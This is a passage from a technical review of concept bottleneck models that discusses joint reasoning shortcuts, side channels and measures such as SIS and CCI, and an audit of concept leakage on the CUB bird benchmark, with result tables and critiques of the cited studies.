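A CBM usually has to learn its label predictor as well as its concepts, so either can be wrong. Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They call a solution a joint reasoning shortcut if it fits the labels perfectly but the concepts, the label predictor or both differ from what was intended.

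Their definition of "intended" is loose enough to allow the concepts to appear in a different order or with their values renamed, for example with 1 meaning "down", as long as the label predictor undoes the change. The crow model described earlier, whose "black wings" and "wedge-shaped tail" units had exchanged meanings, would meet this definition. That makes sense when the units have no names until a person matches them to concepts afterwards. But a user who reads the names on the screen needs them to match what the units represent, and this definition doesn't guarantee that.

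If the lamp model can learn any rule for its two hard concepts, the number of perfect solutions rises from 16 to 168. Eight of these are intended in the generous sense (two orders of the switches, times two ways to code each one), and the other 160 are joint shortcuts. In one of the simplest shortcuts, the "left switch up" unit is on exactly when the lamp is lit, and the label predictor copies it. A linear label predictor can't get the lamp right from the true switch positions, so any model with hard concepts and a linear label predictor that reaches perfect accuracy must have learned a shortcut.

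In one small version of a digit task, Bortolotti and colleagues counted about 64 shortcuts when the developer supplies the rule and about 100,000 when the model learns it. Most of the gap comes from rules that differ only for concept values the model never outputs. Ignoring those differences leaves about 127 shortcuts.

The main theorem gives conditions under which labels alone are enough. It makes three assumptions:

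- The input determines the true concepts, so a sufficiently flexible network could recover them.
- The true concepts determine the label, which means the concept list is complete.
- The label predictor is less confident about a mixture of two concept combinations with different labels than about the more certain of the two alone. Hedging between combinations therefore never pays.

If these assumptions hold and the task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and rule, up to order and renaming. The result applies less directly to ordinary CBMs. A label predictor that ends in a softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, never reaches certainty, so it can only approach the perfect fit that the theorem requires. The proof that such predictors can meet the third assumption also uses a separate weight for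 every combination of concept values, whereas a standard linear CBM has one weight per concept for each label.

### Tests with digits, shapes and driving scenes

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models without concept labels. The table shows results for two of them, a CBM that learned its rule and DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic model that was given the true rule. The numbers are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with 1 being perfect. Before scoring the concepts, the team matched each unit to the true concept it tracked best, so the concept scores don't penalise wrong names. The "rule" column shows how well the CBM's label predictor does on true concepts.

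| Task | CBM: label | CBM: concepts | CBM: rule | DeepProbLog: label | DeepProbLog: concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Class of a scene of simple objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Driving action | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

The first task, predicting the sum, provably has no shortcuts. If the rule is known, a sum of 0 can only come from two zeros, a sum of 1 then identifies the digit 1, and so on up to 9. Both models learned the digits from the sums alone. Whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd, so a model can solve the second task without telling 3 from 7. On that task, the CBM merged many digits into one, and DeepProbLog avoided the problem only in part, even though it was given the true rule.

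The comparison between the first two rows is strong evidence for the theory, because the images and the kind of concept are the same and only the label changes. The driving results are weaker evidence because neither model predicted the actions well, so poor training could explain the poor concepts.

The first task also shows that the absence of shortcuts doesn't guarantee good concepts in practice. The CBM in the table was trained with a small extra loss term that favored spreading its predictions over the available digits. Without that term, its label score was still 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37. The theorem applies to a perfect fit, and a model with a label score of 0.98 can evidently still learn wrong concepts. A developer who selects models by label accuracy would see no difference between the two versions.

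### Partial and full concept labels

A few concept labels may not help if they are consistent with the shortcut. In a variant of the odd-sum task, Bortolotti and colleagues gave a CBM concept labels for two of the ten digits, and its concept score was still only 0.07. The two digits may have been 3 and 4, which the team labelled first in other tests. If so, the likely reason for the low score is that a network can output "3" for every odd digit and "4" for every even one, match all those concept labels, and still get every sum right.

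That variant leaves out training pairs in which an even digit is followed by an odd one. The team then tested the CBM on those pairs, with and without full concept labels. In some runs, they also trained the label predictor directly on true digits and their correct labels, listed in the table as rule examples.

| Concept labels | Rule examples | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
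| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without concept labels, the CBM could reduce each digit to 1 for odd and 0 for even, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answer for every pair in the training data, but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Full concept labels prevent the network from merging digits, but they don't determine how the label predictor handles combinations absent from training, and it still failed on most of the new pairs.

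The results therefore carry over only in part to CBMs with full concept supervision. If the training data cover every combination of concepts and the model fits all the concept labels, only the intended mapping remains. The learned rule can still be wrong for combinations missing from the data, and Bortolotti and colleagues point out that when two concepts are strongly correlated, the label predictor can use either one. The CUB training data use one list of attributes per species, so they contain at most 200 of the 2¹¹² possible combinations, and a person who corrects a single attribute can easily create one that is not among them.

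The theory also explains little about leakage in supervised models. It describes a concept predictor by its average output over all images with the same true concepts, so it misses any information the predictor encodes in how its outputs differ between those images. Its second assumption excludes incomplete concept lists, such as "fur" and "tail" for telling cats from dogs.

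## Do models with a side channel still rely on their concepts?

When a concept list is incomplete, a model that uses only what its concepts mean can't be very accurate. FashionMNIST, for example, is a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) described the pictures with eight broad concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concept values, and so do sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. A label predictor can only guess within each of these groups, which limits it to 60% accuracy. An ordinary network reached 92.7%.

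A side channel can close this gap. The team's own model reached 92.4% with one and 57.1% without. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on CUB and on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, using both the full concept lists and much shorter ones.

| Dataset | Linear classifier on true concepts | CBM with hard concepts | Their model with a side channel | Ordinary network |
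| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 100% | 92.3% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 76.2% | 68.2% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 100% | 69.6% | 71.8% | 68.6% |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 84.9% | 47.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |

The side channel adds over 20 percentage points of accuracy when the concept list is short and very little when it is complete. But missing concepts explain only part of the gain. On CUB, the true values of the 22 concepts would allow 84.9% accuracy, more than any of the models achieved. Much of the hard CBM's poor result must therefore come from errors in recognising those concepts, and the side channel lets a model rely less on the concepts it recognises poorly.

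Developers of language models built around concepts also have to choose whether to keep a side channel. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that adds an uninterpreted remainder to its concept contributions. The developers kept the remainder because removing it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, from about 0.36 to 0.31.

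### Residuals, paired vectors and rules

The simplest side channel is a residual, a list of unnamed numbers that a network r computes from the input. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) write the prediction as y = f(g(x), r(x)), where g predicts the named concept scores and f predicts the label from those scores and the residual. Only the label loss shapes the residual, so its numbers have no predefined meaning. The spare unit that Mahinpei and colleagues added for a missing concept was a residual of length one.

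A CEM has a less obvious side channel. In the design that Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, an image passes through these steps:

1. A network computes two vectors for each concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent".
2. A scoring function computes the concept score p from the two vectors.
3. The model mixes them in proportion to the score: v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻.
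4. The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

If the score for "black wings" is 0.1, the mixture is 10% v⁺ and 90% v⁻. If a person sees that the wings are black and sets the score to 1, the label predictor receives only v⁺. During training, the team randomly corrected each concept's score with a probability of 25% so that the label predictor would learn to respond to corrections.

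But both vectors depend on the image. A crow and a raven can each have a score of 1 for "black wings" while their v⁺ vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is enough to tell the species apart. Rounding the scores doesn't remove this information. The team found that the vectors for "has white wings" placed birds of the same species close together. They took this as a sign of rich concept meaning, but a side channel that carries the species would produce the same pattern.

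The information can also reach the prediction through the choice of a rule. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, built a model that learns a small set of logic rules. Each rule specifies whether each concept must be present, must be absent or is irrelevant. With the concepts "red", "square" and "table", the roles "present, absent, irrelevant" give the rule "it is an apple if it is red and not square". One network scores the concepts, a second network selects a rule for the image, and the model applies that rule to the concepts using ordinary logic. A person can read all the rules before using the model and check, for example, that it never predicts "apple" for something blue.

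The selector is still a neural network with access to the whole image. Debot and colleagues proved that it needs only three rules to produce any answer, whatever the concepts are:

- "Always yes" produces a yes.
- "Yes if every concept is present" produces a no whenever at least one concept is absent.
- "Yes if every concept is absent" produces a no whenever all of them are present.

The selector then becomes, in their words, "a proxy for y". Someone checking one prediction would see a valid rule correctly applied to correct concepts, even though the selector had already determined the answer. To discourage this, the team added a training term that makes rules resemble the concept values of the examples they apply to.

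### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra showed that all these designs fit one formula:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c,z)

Here c is a combination of concept values, z is a value of the side channel, and the sum covers every pair of c and z. Each term multiplies the probabilities of c and z given the input by the probability of the label given both. z is the residual in a residual model, the full set of paired vectors in a CEM, and the selected rule in the rule model. A residual model or CEM computes only one c and one z for each input, so the sum reduces to a single run of the label predictor.

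To test how much a model depends on z, Debot and Marra replace p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input. They call this "bottleneck mode" because the input can then affect the label only through the concepts. A CEM in this mode has one fixed pair of vectors per concept, so the mixtures vary only with the scores. The fixed p(z) can be averaged over the training data or learned.

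The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs that get the same label in bottleneck mode as in normal use. An SIS of 60% means holding the side channel fixed changes the label for 40% of inputs.

A test set gives only an estimate of this share. Debot and Marra bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent inputs, the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 inputs, so a measured SIS of 60% implies a range of 55.7% to 64.3%. The paper's example gives 58% to 62%, but that two-point margin would require about 4,600 inputs.

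A high SIS doesn't establish faithful concept use, because the concept scores themselves can leak information. Any CBM without a side channel has an SIS of 100% by definition, including an ordinary CBM that Kalampalikis and colleagues trained on the eight FashionMNIST concepts. It reached 91.2% accuracy where the true concepts allow 60%, so its scores must have carried a great deal of extra information. Debot and Marra reduced this problem in their experiments by rounding the concepts to yes or no and keeping label gradients out of the concept scores.

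The two modes can also agree because one label is common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease, and a model labels every X-ray correctly in normal use but labels them all "healthy" in bottleneck mode. Its SIS is 90%, although every diagnosis of disease depends on the side channel. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects agreement for chance, would be zero.

### Faces and sums of digits

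Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. One used CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with "male", "young" and "attractive" as the labels and other attributes, such as blond hair and beards, as the concepts. These concepts don't fully determine the labels. The other task, MNIST-Addition, was to add two handwritten digits, with the identity of each digit as the concepts, so the list was complete. The designs differ in what they can compute from the concepts once the side channel is fixed:

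| Design | Side channel | Label predictor | What it can compute from the concepts alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept residual model | One vector | Neural network | Any function |
| CEM | Two vectors per concept | Neural network | Any function |
| Linear residual model | One vector | Linear layer | Linear rules only |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | A new rule for each input | Logic | Linear rules only |
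| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | Choice of a learned rule | Logic | Depends on the number of rules |

When the team tuned the models only for accuracy, SIS was low, even for the residual model and the CEM on the digit task, where the concepts were sufficient and a neural network could have learned to add them. When a model can get the answer from either the concepts or the side channel, nothing in the loss favours the concepts.

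Some details of the test may exaggerate the effect. For models without special training, Debot and Marra fixed a vector side channel at the average of the training vectors. The label predictor may never have received anything like this average, so some labels may have changed only because the input was unfamiliar. For the rule model, they also switched off the training term meant to keep its rules representative, so its low score doesn't show how the original design would have done.

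Linear label predictors have a further reason to use the side channel. Debot and Marra illustrate it with exclusive or (XOR), the rule for the hall lamp described earlier, which a linear layer can't compute from the true switch positions. A side channel with two units solves the problem by doing the difficult part in advance:

| Switches up | Unit for "only left up" | Unit for "only right up" | Sum | Lamp |
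| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| Left only | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| Right only | 0 | 1 | 1 | On |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |

The linear layer now only has to add the two units. The units carry no information beyond what the concepts already contain, but without them, in bottleneck mode, the model gets at most three of the four positions right. If the positions are equally common, a model that is always right in normal use therefore has an SIS of at most 75%.

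The linear models had the same difficulty with digits, where they were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but never both. Each possible sum had its own yes-or-no output. To recognise a sum of 9, a linear output must score the pairs 1 + 8 and 2 + 7 above its threshold, and 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 below it. This is impossible because the first two pairs use the same four weights as the last two, so their combined scores are equal.

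But that result depends on the choice of output. If the model instead scored each of the 19 possible sums and picked the highest, a linear layer could add the digits perfectly. It would give each candidate sum k the score ks − k²/2, where s is the sum of the two digits. For s = 9, the candidates 8, 9 and 10 score 40, 40.5 and 40. The digit task therefore makes linear label predictors look more dependent on a side channel than they have to be, whereas the limit shown by the lamp applies to any choice of output.

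Debot and Marra use these cases to separate two properties that people often treat as one. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow the step that computes the label from its inputs, as with a short rule or a linear layer. It has representation interpretability if those inputs have a known meaning. A linear layer that depends on a single unnamed unit has only functional interpretability, and a large neural network applied only to concepts has only representation interpretability. Simplifying the function can make the inputs harder to interpret, because the side channel must then compute what the simple function can't.

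The conflict can be avoided. The rule model also did poorly on digits at first, although a large enough set of rules can express addition. Debot and Marra then gave it rules from decision trees trained on true concepts and labels, and let it learn three more. Accuracy and SIS both became nearly perfect, so the obstacle in this case had been how the model learned its rules.

### Training models to use their concepts

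SIS counts agreements, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Debot and Marra instead penalise the distance between the label probabilities in the two modes:

loss = label loss + α × concept loss + β × distance between the modes

The weight β sets how strongly training discourages use of the side channel. The model also learns the fixed value of z, so the label predictor is trained on that value.

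On the digit task, the penalty lowered the accuracy of the residual model and the CEM only slightly, and both became accurate while hardly using the side channel. On CelebA, developers have to trade accuracy against a higher SIS. The most accurate linear residual model reached 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty shifted many of the largest weights for predicting "young" from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair". The 0.19-point drop is at the low end because the comparison uses the most accurate penalised model, and raising the SIS lowers accuracy further. The penalty also made interventions more effective. Correcting a concept in these models doesn't change the side channel, so a correction can have more effect when the label depends less on the side channel.

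Other teams encourage concept use in different ways. Kalampalikis and colleagues drop the whole side channel at random during training, so that the label predictor has to manage without it some of the time. They measure the result with Concept Channel Importance (CCI), which uses Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among contributors. Let v be the reduction in prediction loss that a set of inputs provides. The credit for the concepts is the average of what they add alone and what they add to the side channel:

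φ_c = ½ [v(concepts) + v(both) − v(side channel)]

CCI is this credit divided by v(both). The team recommends keeping it above 0.5, so that the concepts contribute more than the side channel. Dropping the side channel more often raised CCI and made interventions more effective. On CUB, the model kept nearly the same accuracy with up to 55% of the concepts removed. When the team dropped the side channel 80% of the time, CCI stayed above 0.5 even with 90% of the concepts removed. When they dropped it 10% of the time, CCI fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were removed.

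CCI and SIS can give quite different impressions of the same model. On FashionMNIST with eight concepts, the team's model had a CCI of 0.80. It labelled 92.4% of the pictures correctly, but the concepts alone allow at most 60%. If its concept scores don't leak, the two modes must disagree on at least 32% of the pictures, so SIS can't exceed 68%. In general, SIS can't exceed 100% minus the accuracy that the side channel adds. Whether relying on the side channel is a fault depends on what it supplies. Here its outputs varied widely for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts can't identify, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can. That is close to the extra information that Espinosa Zarlenga defends as harmless.

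A developer can also train the concept part first, as in the hybrid model from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). The developer fits the concept part, freezes it, and then fits a residual predictor to the remaining error. A user can later remove the residual predictor to see what the concepts predict alone. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that adding a residual predictor slightly raised accuracy and had no significant effect on how much interventions helped. The tests covered only cases where interventions already worked poorly, so they don't show whether a residual predictor would make interventions less effective in a model that responds well to them.

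In *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) alternate the two stages within each batch of training data. The first trains a classifier on the concepts alone, and the second freezes that classifier and trains the residual to improve on it. They then try to eliminate the residual by turning its vectors into named concepts one at a time. They pull each vector towards the closest words in a list of candidates, using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and words in the same space. This added "nectar", for example, which helped separate honeybees from dragonflies.

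The added concepts raised accuracy on a set of fruit images from 43.6% to 66.2%, and on CUB from 59.9% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images in ten classes, the finished model reached 88.0%, compared with 88.6% for a classifier with no concepts. Every input to the finished model's label predictor has a name, but a vector close to the word "nectar" may respond to something else, such as the flower behind the bee.

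Debot and Marra compared their penalty with versions of two of these methods, Kalampalikis and colleagues' random dropping and Shang and colleagues' separate training passes, using the residual model on CelebA. Dropping the side channel raised SIS only up to the point where accuracy began to fall, and separating the two training passes raised it only slightly. The penalty did better than either, but it had an advantage because it directly trains the two modes to agree. The dropping method trains the label predictor to work with a side channel of zeros, whereas the paper's stated procedure is to test models without the penalty using the average vector. Their version of Shang and colleagues' method also left out the step that turns residuals into named concepts.

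Another strategy is to stop the residual from duplicating the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues describe three ways to do this: transforming the concepts and residual together to remove correlations, penalising correlation between the two, and penalising their mutual information, which also covers non-linear dependence. Debot and Marra object that a residual unrelated to the concepts can still determine the label. Separation could even be harmful in the rule model. If the concepts are complete, the selector needs information about them to choose a suitable rule, and would otherwise choose at random.

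Marcou and colleagues keep the dependence between concepts and residual units. Their model treats the two as jointly Gaussian, so correcting a concept also shifts the residual units correlated with it. They also add a loss that penalizes wrong label predictions when every concept is set to its true value. They tested this loss on CUB with 22 concepts and either 20 or 500 residual units. Without the loss, the model with 20 units still responded to corrections, but correcting the concepts in the model with 500 units left its accuracy almost unchanged. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, so the difference was in how much their label predictions depended on the concepts. With the loss, both models responded strongly to corrections.

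A model can respond to corrections and still rely heavily on a side channel, as Debot and Marra point out. When all 22 concepts were corrected, Marcou and colleagues' model with 20 residual units was over 90% accurate, while a linear classifier given the same true concepts reached 84.9%. Some of the model's correct labels therefore came from information in the residual or from combinations of concepts that a linear classifier can't use.

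## How much of the accuracy on the standard bird benchmark do the concepts explain?

On CUB, a model could in principle name every bird from the usual 112 concepts alone, since Marcou and colleagues' linear classifier identified every species from the true concept values. In their 2026 audit of the benchmark, Saralajew and colleagues ran a similar test with the same concepts, but they used the values that annotators had recorded for each photograph. Their best classifier named the right species for only 37.5% of the test photographs.

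### Species-level and per-image labels

For each photograph in CUB, a single crowdworker marked 312 yes-or-no attributes and rated the certainty of each answer, from 1 for "not visible" to 4 for "definitely". Koh and colleagues found these per-image labels noisy, partly because the workers weren't bird experts. For the same species, some workers marked the belly as red and others as rufous, a reddish brown.

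Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the photographs of crows, every photograph of a crow got the label "black wings". The team then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that giving all photographs of a species the same labels is only approximately right, since parts of a bird can be hidden and males, females and young birds can look different.

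Most later studies of CBMs on CUB kept these labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) follows the same procedure because it improves performance, but warns that it could make models less fair in some cases. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the CEM, they used the 112 attributes as an example of a complete concept set. Espinosa Zarlenga later pointed out that the set is complete by construction, because each species has its own list of values.

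When all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, a network can work out the concepts from the species. The correct answer for "black wings" is "yes" even if a photograph shows only a crow's head, and a network that recognises every species can reach a concept accuracy of 100%.

A network can have high concept accuracy even if it is mediocre at recognizing species. Suppose it names 75% of birds correctly and mistakes the rest for similar species whose concept lists differ from the right one in 20 of the 112 entries. Then 0.25 × 20/112 = 4.5% of its concept values are wrong, so its concept accuracy is 95.5%. The CEMs in the audit had a concept accuracy of 94.9%.

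Saralajew and colleagues compared the two sets of labels and found that they agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Counting only the pairs where the annotator was certain, about 55% of the total, raised agreement to just 84%. The team gives three reasons for the mismatch:

- The pose, an obstacle or low resolution hides part of the bird.
- The vote removes real variation within a species, such as differences between the sexes.
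- Annotators make mistakes. One worker marked body and tail attributes in a photograph that shows only a head.

Hidden parts, the most obvious reason for the disagreements, can explain at most about 35% of them. Those are the cases where the species-level label is "yes" and the annotator answered "no", as happens when a wing is hidden. In the other 65%, the annotator marked an attribute that the vote had ruled out for the species.

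The agreement figure also implies that a table of each species' typical concepts, applied to correctly identified birds, would match about 82% of the per-image labels. CEMs trained on species-level labels matched 81.2%, and joint CBMs matched 81.1%, so these models did no better than such a table at predicting what annotators recorded in individual photographs.

Saralajew and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model can score well above 82% on species-level labels only by predicting concepts that aren't visible. The 18% disagreement between per-image and species-level labels includes annotators' errors, and a vote over about 59 photographs per species corrects many of those. A network that judged every visible concept correctly would therefore agree with the vote more often than the annotators did. CEMs trained on per-image labels matched 79.8% of those labels but 84.1% of the species-level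 ones. Training may have averaged out the annotators' mistakes, or the CEMs may have recognised the species and learned its typical concepts.

### What the true concepts can predict

To measure how well the concepts predict the species, the team trained classifiers on the true per-image values of the 112 concepts, without any pictures. They left out species-level values because a classifier could use them to look up the species. A small neural network with two hidden layers was the most accurate, at 37.5%. When the team blanked out values that annotators had rated as not visible, the network's accuracy stayed the same, while boosted decision trees reached 36.0% and a linear classifier 32.5%. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

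Three quite different classifiers gave similar results, so the limit seems to lie mainly in the annotations. But Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a "reference band", and a faithful CBM could score higher, partly because the annotations are noisy. If two species differ in a single attribute and one annotation in five is wrong, a classifier that relies on the annotations can tell them apart only 80% of the time, although the attribute itself separates them perfectly. A network that examines the photograph could judge that attribute more reliably than the annotator did.

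Yes-or-no labels also discard detail that a continuous score can legitimately reflect, as with joint-space narrowing in the knee X-rays. The classifiers also had little training data, since the standard split has 4,796 training photographs, or about 24 per species. When the team kept only the values that annotators were certain of, accuracy fell to about 25%, because this removed information along with the noise.

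So the gap between 37.5% and the 70% or more that many CBMs reach is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that those models misuse their concepts. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison with models that have an explicit side channel. The study assembled 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 per-image attributes and estimated how much information about the species each set leaves unexplained. The baseline models averaged 77.9% accuracy over these sets, and accuracy was only modestly lower with sets that explained less. When a model has a side channel, its accuracy on CUB is evidently a poor measure of how informative its concepts are.

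### What the displayed scores can predict

A model can exceed the reference accuracy through leakage into its concept scores or through a side channel. To separate the two, Saralajew and colleagues trained joint CBMs and CEMs on each set of labels, from three random starting points each. They then froze the models and fitted linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores alone.

The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus the probe's. If the probe extracts everything useful from the scores, a positive gap means the model uses information the user can't see. A second probe received the scores rounded to yes or no. For the CEMs, a third probe received the internal vectors from which the model predicts the label. All figures in the table are percentages.

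| Model and training labels | Concept accuracy | Model's own species accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEM, per-image | 79.8 | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Joint CBM, per-image | 80.2 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
| CEM, species-level | 94.9 | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Joint CBM, species-level | 94.8 | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |

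With per-image labels, the CEM's bypass gap is 15.3 percentage points. The probe on its vectors recovers all of the missing accuracy, which shows that the information is in the vectors. With species-level labels, the gap shrinks to 7.2 points. This is expected because those labels train the scores to reproduce each species' list, leaving less for the vectors to add.

The rounded scores show the same difference between the labels. Under per-image labels, rounding lowers the CEM's probe accuracy from 52.2% to 38.8%, close to what the true annotations support. Under species-level labels, rounding lowers it by less than one point, because the pattern of yes-or-no answers is enough to identify most species. Developers who round the scores to prevent leakage would therefore gain very little on the usual version of CUB.

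The joint CBM has bypass gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points, which are harder to interpret. An ordinary CBM has no side channel, so if its label predictor uses exactly the displayed scores, an ideal probe would do at least as well as the model. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may arise because they trained the CBM's label predictor together with the rest of the network, but trained the probe on fixed scores. If the same problem affects the CEM, it could account for half of the CEM's 7.2-point gap under species-level labels, but very little of its 15.3-point gap under per-image labels.

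The scores could contain information that a linear probe can't use. The team argues that its probes are strong enough because the same kind of probe matches or nearly matches the CEM's own accuracy when given the vectors, but this only shows that the species is easy to read from the vectors. Another of the team's results suggests that some scores do contain information the probe misses. For one model in the later experiments, the probe was right 42.8% of the time with continuous scores and 46.0% with rounded ones. Rounding can't add information, so the probe given continuous scores must have missed information worth at least three points of accuracy. The bypass gaps could therefore be off by a few points.

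In another test, which needed no probe, the team rounded a CEM's concept scores and found the species whose official list of 112 values matched them most closely. The closest list differed from the rounded scores in only 3.9 places on average, and it belonged to the correct species for 70.5% of the photographs. But it agreed with the CEM's own species prediction for only 79.5%. For the other 20.5%, a user who looked up the displayed concepts in the species lists would arrive at a different bird from the one the model named.

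### How species information gets into the scores

The CBM results show that scores can support far more than 37.5% accuracy without any side channel. Saralajew and colleagues suspected four design choices: features that cover the whole image, features that all concepts share, scores that depend on the magnitude of the features, and training with the label loss. They varied three of these in a common design that works as follows:

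1. A network computes features at many locations in the photograph.
2. For each concept, the model compares the features at every location with a learned vector. It uses only the angle between the two, so magnitude has no effect.
3. The best match anywhere in the photograph becomes the concept score.
4. After training, a linear probe predicts the species from the frozen scores.

Since the probe receives only the concept scores, its accuracy measures how much species information those scores contain. To limit what each score can depend on, the team replaced a standard network, ResNet50, with BagNets, whose features each depend on a small square patch of the image. The largest patch was 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the area of the 224-pixel-wide image. All the models in the table used species-level labels.

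| Image area behind each feature | Features | Label loss | Concept accuracy | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most or all of the image | Separate for each concept | No | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate for each concept | No | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Separate for each concept | No | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Separate for each concept | No | 76.2% | 15.9% |
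| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate for each concept | Yes | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| Most or all of the image | Shared | No | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | No | 77.2% | 20.6% |

The model in the first row has no side channel and never trains on the label loss, yet its scores support 72% accuracy. Restricting each feature to a 33-pixel patch lowers accuracy by 29 points. The team concludes that most of the species information in the ResNet50 model's scores comes from visual context beyond a small patch.

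The smaller patches are weaker evidence of the same effect. A patch of 9 pixels often can't contain the shape of a bill or the pattern of a wing, so the model also gets worse at recognising legitimate concepts. Its 16% accuracy is well below what the true annotations support. The two effects are hard to separate under species-level labels, because a model that loses the ability to recognise species will also lose concept accuracy.

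Models trained on per-image labels allow a better comparison. Among these, the 33-pixel model had an AUC of 0.70 for the concepts, against 0.67 for the CEM and 0.64 for the joint CBM. AUC is more informative than accuracy here because most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model can get a high concept accuracy by usually answering "no". A probe on the 33-pixel model's scores identified the species only 25% of the time, compared with 52% for the CEM and 57% for the joint CBM. The 33-pixel model was therefore slightly better at telling present concepts from absent ones, even though its scores contained far less information about the species. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the 33-pixel model used a different network and received photographs cropped around the bird.

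In the row with the label loss, the scores gained species information while concept accuracy fell sharply, as described earlier. The label loss doesn't always lower concept accuracy this much. The joint CBM in the audit was also trained with it, using features from the whole photograph, and its concept accuracy was 94.8%. This is probably because recognising the species satisfies both losses when the labels are species-level, so the losses hardly conflict if the network can use the whole bird. A model that sees only small patches may have to distort its concept scores to predict the species. However, the two models also differ in other ways, and the team didn't test this explanation.

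The other two suspected causes have less support. Sharing features between concepts reduced probe accuracy from 72% to 65% with the whole image and from 43% to 21% with small patches. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to their angle-based scores. One shared feature vector can't point toward several different concepts at once, so raising the score for "black" can lower the score for "striped" when both apply to the same wing. The result is weak evidence about sharing in an ordinary CBM, which doesn't use angles.

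The team ran a separate experiment on magnitude with a standard CBM. The magnitudes of the features and concept weights accounted for 99.7% of the variation in its scores. When the team fixed both, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They infer that magnitude carries information about the species. But the angle-based ResNet50 model also ignores magnitude, and its scores still support 72% accuracy, or 65% with shared features. Removing magnitude therefore doesn't always remove species information, so the drop may have more to do with how that particular CBM was able to learn.

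The team describes the ablation as evidence about mechanisms, not an exact breakdown of the accuracy by cause. They didn't test every combination of design choices, and replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet may change more than the patch size. The comparison with the true annotations is also imprecise. With separate features and no label loss, the 33-pixel model's scores support 43% accuracy under species-level labels and 25% under per-image labels. The team places both within the reference band around 37% but never says how wide the band is.

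Similar amounts of information can also differ in content. In the team's localisation tests, the 33-pixel model trained on species-level labels often based its scores for wings and tails on the head.

### Comparing models by their accuracy on CUB

Ranking the models by accuracy can be misleading. In the audit, with per-image labels, the CEM beats the joint CBM by 9.3 points on species accuracy, but the CBM leads by 5.0 points when the comparison counts only what a linear probe can predict from the displayed scores. With species-level labels, the CEM's lead shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.7 under the same comparison. Higher probe accuracy isn't necessarily better either, since the CBM's scores contain more information about the species but are slightly worse at identifying per-image concepts.

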